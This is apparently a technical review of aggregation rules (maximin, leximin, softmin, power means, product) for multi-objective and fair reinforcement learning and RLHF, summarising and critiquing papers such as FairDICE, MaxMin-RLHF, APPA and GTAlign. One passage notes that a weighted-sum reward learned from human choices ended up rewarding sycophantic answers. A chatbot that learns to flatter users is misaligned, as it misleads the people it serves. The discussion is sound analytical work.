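Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make an agent fairer without retraining it. They trained agents on the plain sum, then added a second network that estimates how each action would affect the rank-weighted score, given the rewards so far. While the agent runs, this network shifts the agent's choices towards fairer actions. In the hardest task, the agent harvests four crops that regrow at different speeds. They used three standard learning methods, PPO, A2C and DQN. Each cell shows the total harvest, followed by the worst crop's harvest.

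| Method | Trained on the sum | Trained on the rank-weighted rule | Trained on the sum, then steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700 / 0.01 | 483 / 52 | 804 / 0.03 |
| A2C | 600 / 0.01 | 614 / 0.00 | 695 / 0.02 |
| DQN | 530 / 0.09 | 619 / 0.05 | 639 / 0.22 |

Only PPO trained directly on the rank-weighted rule gathered a worthwhile amount of every crop. A2C and DQN trained on the same rule gathered almost nothing of the worst crop, so the learning method mattered as much as the rule. Steering raised the total in all three cases but hardly helped the worst crop. The steered solutions, which Siddique and colleagues call fair as well as efficient, are less uneven than before, but with PPO one crop still makes up 724 of the 804 points.

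Steering raised the totals of the agents trained on the sum, so these agents had not learned to maximise it. Fairness appears to reduce PPO's total by 31% when we compare 483 with 700, but the reduction is at least 40% when we compare 483 with 804, which turned out to be attainable.

Siddique and colleagues say that the rule has to apply to average returns to guarantee fair treatment, and they criticise earlier work for averaging the rule's value over runs. However, their own steering network learns to predict the average of the rule's value. Their theorem treats the two goals as equivalent, but under a rank-weighted rule they can differ when returns vary from run to run. In testing, they averaged the returns before applying the rule.

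### Maximising the product

FairDICE, the method for learning from recorded behaviour, applies its rule to average returns. Its setting α equals 1 − p in the power mean, so α = 0 gives the sum and α = 1 gives the product. According to *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), a replication study, most of the experiments used the product.

In one test, Kim and colleagues placed three goals in a building with four rooms, and each goal gave reward on a different objective. The agent learned from 300 recordings of random wandering. Jain's index measures how evenly the reward is spread across the objectives. With three objectives, it ranges from 1/3, when one objective gets all the reward, to 1, when all three get the same amount.

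| | Random wandering | Agent maximising the sum | Agent maximising the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| Jain's index | 0.710 | 0.500 | 0.996 |
| Sum of logarithms | −16.10 | −17.33 | −10.77 |

The agent that maximised the sum favoured the nearest goal. The other agent gave up about 5% of the total to visit all three almost equally. The first agent did even worse than random wandering on the logarithmic score, which ranks profiles in the same order as the product. Balancing the visits reduced the total only slightly because the other goals were not much harder to reach, unlike the slow crops in the harvest task.

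Kim and colleagues also varied α in 1,000 randomly generated environments and averaged the results. As expected, higher values made the returns more even. More surprisingly, the total return stayed high over a wide range of α. Kim and colleagues suggest that a curved rule rewards the agent less for very large returns, and so keeps it closer to behaviour that the recordings cover. If so, a curved rule can help an agent with limited data even when its designer only cares about the total.

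Kim and colleagues ran a harder comparison on simulated robots. Five tasks had two objectives, such as speed and energy use, and a sixth had three. The competing methods took preference weights as input, so the researchers tried 30 weightings for each two-objective task and 50 for the three-objective one, and kept the one that gave the best product. FairDICE matched or beat these results without a search, and it needs only one extra number per objective.

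### Would maximin paralyse an agent with dozens of objectives?

In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, a 2021 workshop paper, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas object that strict maximin or leximin might become "overly inflexible" with dozens of objectives. They add that a cautious agent compares each action with doing nothing, and will then usually choose to do nothing.

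This is a conjecture, and their experiments do not test it. The agents had two or three objectives, and none used strict maximin or leximin. In the workshop paper, Smith and colleagues use "leximin" to mean a fixed order of named objectives, as in TLO, rather than a comparison of sorted scores. The closest thing to evidence is the TLO agent that stopped making progress while holding two bottles. It shows how a strict priority can stall an agent, but that agent had two objectives and stalled only during learning.

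The argument also relies on scoring every action by the change it makes, so that doing nothing scores zero on all objectives. If the agent scores the resulting levels instead, maximin and leximin are this restrictive only when the levels are about equal.

Soft rules loosen the restriction without removing it. Suppose an action gains 1 point on one objective and loses 0.02 on each of several others, while doing nothing scores zero on all of them. Maximin and leximin reject the action if even one objective loses. MORE accepts it when up to 31 objectives lose, SFELLA up to 34 and the plain sum up to 49. The soft rules are therefore much closer to the sum than to maximin when losses are small. They become stricter as losses grow, as their designers intended.

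Smith and colleagues suggest that a stuck agent should ask a person for help. It would ask when the curved rule blocks an action the plain sum would have chosen and no other usable plan remains. The agent with the two bottles would meet this condition. With dozens of objectives, though, the agent might need help so often that the person would end up making the decisions.

Few of the later experiments have anywhere near dozens of objectives. The advertising task had seven, and Kim and colleagues showed a FairDICE agent spreading its visits over eight goals, but gave no scores for it. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) handles far more. Its objectives are the rewards of overlapping demographic groups, and one goal is to maximise the lowest expected reward of any group, which is maximin. Its algorithms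 remain efficient even when the number of groups is exponentially large, provided a suitable solver is available for the simpler subproblems.

So a long list of objectives need not make maximin too hard to compute, but the resulting policy could still be too timid. This is less likely when the objectives are the rewards of different groups of people, because each group's reward is a reweighting of the same underlying reward, and many actions will probably help several groups at once. Smith and colleagues were worried about dozens of conflicting human values. Testing that case would mean training strict maximin, leximin and softmin agents on the same tasks, adding conflicting objectives a few at a time, and counting how often each agent chose to do nothing.

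## Experiments with language models trained on several objectives

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People, or another language model, read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score, and then use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot produce answers with higher scores. If there are separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, or for different groups of people, each answer gets several scores, and the developers have to choose an aggregation rule to combine them into the single number that training requires.

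Maximin, leximin and softmin need scores whose levels can be compared across objectives, but reward models trained on comparisons between answers don't provide them. These models are usually trained on the assumption that a person prefers the first of two answers with probability 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to every safety score fits the data equally well. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, make the levels comparable by assuming that a known baseline model has the same average score on every objective.

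### Seven rules that performed alike

Williams ran an early comparison of seven rules for combining objectives: a weighted sum, the minimum, a softmin-weighted average, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, the lower-third quantile, the median and the product. This softmin-weighted average can fall when a score rises. Williams used GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge pairs of answers on about a dozen principles, including factuality, toxicity, empathy and conciseness, and trained a separate preference model for each principle. The chatbots ranged from GPT-2-medium to Llama-2-7B, but Williams used only GPT-2-medium to compare the rules after training.

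Williams first checked, without training any chatbots, how often each rule gave the higher value to the answer that people had preferred. This test left out the rule with the variance. The other six all did better than a single overall preference model, and about equally well. In the second test, GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from copies of GPT-2-medium trained under the seven rules. All seven easily beat the single preference model, and the differences between them were indistinguishable from noise. Human raters saw only chatbots trained with the weighted sum or with a single preference model.

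Williams suggests that the benefit came from splitting preferences into principles, and that the theoretical advantages of some rules may be limited in practice. But the principles were also correlated, some fairly strongly, which makes different rules more likely to rank answers the same way. For twelve independent, normally distributed scores with the same mean and spread, the correlation between an answer's lowest score and its average is 0.51. If every two scores have a correlation of 0.5, it rises to 0.90, and the answer with the higher minimum will usually have the higher average too.

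The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, may also have missed real differences, because it picked the better answer overall, whereas the minimum should mainly change how a chatbot does on its worst principle. For example, Williams took the weights for the sum from a regression on human choices, and avoiding sycophancy got a negative weight because people had tended to prefer the more sycophantic answers. The weighted sum therefore rewarded sycophancy (and violated strong Pareto), while the minimum could only penalise it. A judge of overall quality might not notice this difference, or might share the human raters' preference for sycophantic answers.

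GPT-2-medium may also be too small to respond to small differences in its reward. A better test would score each trained chatbot on every principle separately and compare the lowest scores. Without such a test, the study is weak evidence that the rules would agree when objectives conflict.

### Groups that disagree

Conflict is more likely when the scores belong to groups of people with different opinions. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, argues that no single reward model can represent such groups, and proposes one for each group. The developers average each group's reward over all questions and answers. They then apply maximin by training the chatbot to raise the lowest average, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

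In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (April 2026) compared the minimum with the plain average and their own adaptive rule. They trained Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B on two sets of opinion surveys. GlobalQA has 2,554 multiple-choice questions and groups people by country, while OpinionQA groups Americans by characteristics such as religion, income and party. In the main task, the model makes a single prediction, used for all groups, of the share of people who would choose each option. Each group's score measures how close this prediction is to the group's own answers, as estimated by another model.

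The adaptive rule, APPA, keeps a running average h of each group's score and gives the group a weight proportional to exp(−10h). Softmin with a sharpness of 10 would give the same weights. The full formula adds a logarithm and an exponential, but these change little because the weights add up to 1 and the scores lie between 0 and 1. APPA therefore behaves much like softmin applied to the groups' averages. It switches to the plain average once a fairness index reaches 0.99. The index measures how similar the groups' scores are on each question, averaged over the questions, and equals 1 when they are always identical. On GlobalQA, the results were:

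| Model | Rule | Fairness index | Average group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Minimum | 0.9995 | 0.834 | 0.808 |
| Gemma | Average | 0.9695 | 0.839 | 0.812 |
| Gemma | APPA | 0.9994 | 0.861 | 0.843 |
| Llama | Minimum | 0.9994 | 0.826 | 0.801 |
| Llama | Average | 0.9694 | 0.826 | 0.802 |
| Llama | APPA | 0.9995 | 0.848 | 0.834 |
| Qwen | Minimum | 0.9993 | 0.810 | 0.786 |
| Qwen | Average | 0.9693 | 0.726 | 0.706 |
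| Qwen | APPA | 0.9996 | 0.824 | 0.809 |

Training on the minimum gave nearly perfect fairness indices, but the worst group always did better under APPA. With Gemma and Llama, the worst group also did very slightly better under the plain average than under the minimum.

Training on the minimum can lower the worst group's test score if training and testing calculate the minimum differently. In training, the rule takes the lowest group's score on each question. In testing, the researchers average each group's score over all questions and then take the lowest average. Suppose two groups can get scores of (1, 0.4) or (0.5, 0.5) on one question, and (0.4, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) on another. Maximizing the minimum selects (0.5, 0.5) both times, which makes the groups equal on each question and gives each an average of 0.5. The other two answers would give each group an average of 0.7.

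The weak training signal from the other groups and errors in the estimated scores, both known weaknesses of the hard minimum, may also have contributed. APPA reduces all three problems to some degree, so we can't tell from the study which mattered most. Training on the lowest running average, which is closer to the objective in *MaxMin-RLHF*, would separate the effect of the order of averaging from the effect of the rule's sharpness.

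The minimum did better when the models had to rank the options instead of predicting shares. In the ranking task, the worst group scored higher under the minimum than under the average in all six combinations of model and survey. On OpinionQA, the minimum also beat APPA with two of the three models, by 0.294 to 0.285 with Llama and by 0.237 to 0.230 with Qwen. Srewa and colleagues also found their largest gain over averaging, 28%, in the ranking task. With Gemma, the worst country scored 0.461 under APPA and 0.359 under averaging. But Gemma's worst country had scored 0.434 before a preliminary round of training on each question's most common answer, which cut the score to 0.329. Most of APPA's improvement therefore only reversed that drop.

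The fairness index deserves less weight than the group scores. With Gemma, the worst group scores 0.026 below the average group under the minimum and 0.027 below it under averaging. The large difference in the index therefore barely appears in the groups' overall scores. The index is also exactly 0.0300 lower under averaging than under the minimum for all three models, which is odd for separate training runs.

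### A power mean as a series of weighted sums

Changing the rule normally means training the model again. The weighted sum is an exception if the developers already have a separate model for each objective. Under the usual penalty for departing from the original model, the best model's probability for each answer is proportional to the original probability times exp(r/b), where r is the reward and b is the strength of the penalty. Adding rewards therefore corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the developers can combine the models by raising each one's probability for an answer to the power of its objective's weight, multiplying the results, and rescaling the products to add up to 1 across all answers.

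This shortcut doesn't work for other power means, because the power mean of several rewards isn't a sum of separate terms. Xiong and Singh get around this by repeatedly changing the weights:

1. Choose a target c, and consider all profiles whose power mean is at least c.
2. Combine the models using equal weights, and estimate the average score on each objective.
3. Find the profile in the target set that is nearest to these averages. The difference between the two is the gain still needed on each objective.
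4. Rescale the needed gains to add up to 1, average them with those from earlier rounds, and use the result as the weights for the next round.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the newly combined model.

For example, suppose two objectives average 1 and 9, p is 1/2 and the target is 5. The current power mean is ((√1 + √9)/2)² = 4. The nearest profile that reaches 5 is about (1.96, 9.44), so the needed gains are 0.96 and 0.44, and the new weights are about 0.69 and 0.31 before averaging with earlier rounds. The lower score gets more weight because raising it by a given amount increases the power mean more.

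Xiong and Singh tested seven rounds of this method on versions of Llama-2-7B trained separately for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. With p = 1/2 and equal importance for harmlessness and helpfulness, the final model was 0.015 from the target set, while an equally weighted sum of the same models was 0.103 away. For harmlessness and humour, the two distances were almost the same, 0.720 and 0.723. A model trained directly on the power mean was much farther away, at 1.314 for the first pair and 1.970 for the second. Power means need non-negative scores, so the researchers had replaced negative rewards with zero, and small improvements to a negative score therefore did not raise the power mean.

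In the tested version, the final model is still based on a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights suited to the power mean. It can therefore reach only profiles that some weighted sum would select, and its advantage comes from finding better weights. Xiong and Singh prove convergence for a different version, which chooses at random among the models from all the rounds and so can reach mixtures of their profiles.

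### The product in GTAlign

*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two scores, "user welfare" and "LLM welfare". Both include the quality and length of the answer. User welfare also includes the time the model takes to reason, while LLM welfare includes how well the model follows a required format for reasoning about the interaction as a game. The reward is the square root of the product of the two scores.

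They justify the product with three requirements. Swapping the two scores must not change the result, raising one without lowering the other must always increase it, and it must be zero whenever either score is zero. The last two conflict, because going from (0, 1) to (0, 2) must increase the result under the second but leave it at zero under the third. Applying the second requirement only to positive scores removes the conflict. The three requirements still rule out the sum, but every equally weighted power mean with p at or below zero satisfies them, as the product does.

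Their experiments also include a model trained on the equal-weight sum. The first number in each pair is user welfare and the second is LLM welfare:

| Task | Trained on the sum | Total | Trained on the product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.292, 0.626 | 0.918 | 0.417, 0.611 | 1.028 |
| Writing | 0.397, 0.780 | 1.177 | 0.465, 0.753 | 1.218 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618, 0.798 | 1.416 | 0.656, 0.816 | 1.472 |
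| Safety | 0.620, 0.804 | 1.424 | 0.622, 0.824 | 1.446 |

The model trained on the product has the higher total in every task, so the other model clearly had not learned to maximise the sum. The results therefore depend on how well training worked as well as on which outcomes each rule ranks highest, as with the steered agents in the harvest task. The product may have helped by giving more weight to user welfare, which was the lower score throughout. But the product is not used at every step. The model is instructed to compare its possible replies by adding the two welfare estimates, although Zhu and colleagues describe this step as maximising the geometric mean of the two.

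### Varying only the rule

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) examines which comparisons developers should pay people to label when they can afford only 20% of them and an AI model labels the rest. Each simulated person has a score for how accurately the labels reflect their preferences. The method chooses comparisons to maximise a weighted sum of (score + 0.5)^ρ/ρ, so ρ acts like the power p in a power mean.

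Changing ρ from 1 to −5, with equal weights, raised the average score of the worst-represented tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. The effect was small because the scores were close together. In one dataset, before any human labelling, the average was about 0.82 and the lowest tenth averaged about 0.77. After adding 0.5 to both, the rule with ρ = −5 gives a small gain at the lower level only about 25% more weight than the same gain at the higher one. By contrast, doubling the weight of a chosen group at ρ = 1 raised that group's score by 9 to 10 points.

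These differences nearly vanished after Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the labels. They tested four combinations of ρ and group weight on two datasets. When the models predicted new choices by the same people, no measure, including accuracy for the worst-represented tenth and for the favoured group, varied by more than 0.13 points across the four settings. In contrast, selecting comparisons with their method instead of at random gained at least 0.37 points. The differences shrank partly because the label score counts every purchased label as perfectly accurate, while the trained model has to predict choices it hasn't seen. The experiment tested a rule for buying labels, so a rule inside the training reward could still have a larger effect.

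### A convex set of impacts

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (August 2026) that many of these problems have a simpler form. They assume that each person values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, with different weights for different people, and that a model chooses between two answers to each question. A model's impact is the average change in each feature compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature.

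A model's parameters affect welfare in a complicated way, but welfare is linear in the impact. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the attainable impacts, together with their limits, form a convex polytope. Maximising a weighted sum of people's welfare is then a linear problem, with or without a chosen minimum for everyone. Random choice also serves as a common zero point for everyone's welfare, which ordinary reward models lack.

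Suppose a model faces two equally common kinds of question. If it always chooses the first answer instead of choosing at random, Ann gains 3 points and Bob loses 1 on the first kind, and each gains 1 point on the second. Always choosing the first answer maximises the sum, giving Ann 4 points and Bob 0. Under maximin, the model chooses at random on the first kind and always chooses the first answer on the second, giving each of them 1 point.

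The planner can get the maximin result from a weighted sum by setting everyone's floor at the highest attainable minimum, 1 here, and maximising the sum subject to those floors. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the solution also maximises a sum without floors that gives extra weight to anyone whose floor would otherwise be broken. In the example, Bob needs three times Ann's weight. But with those weights, Ann's gains and Bob's losses on the first kind of question cancel, so every way of answering it gives the same weighted sum. The planner therefore needs the floors as well as the weights to find (1, 1).

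They applied the method to 2,387 people's choices between chatbot answers, after reducing each answer to 15 features. Under the plain sum, some people did worse than they would have with random choices. Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell further as the floors rose, mainly because protecting a few people substantially reduced everyone else's welfare. These results were calculated from estimated preferences, without retraining any chatbots, and a floor protects people only as far as the features capture what they care about.

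Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that when developers pool everyone's labels into one reward model, the trained model has the same average impact as picking a random labeller for each question and following that person's choice. This holds if the questions in training and use are the same. When people choose consistently, this amounts to counting votes, and it ignores how much each person cares.

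Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe an alternative that preserves disagreement. They learn a collection of reward functions in which the share that score one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer that answer. Each function produces its own model, so a developer can choose among the models at random or show users several answers when people disagree.
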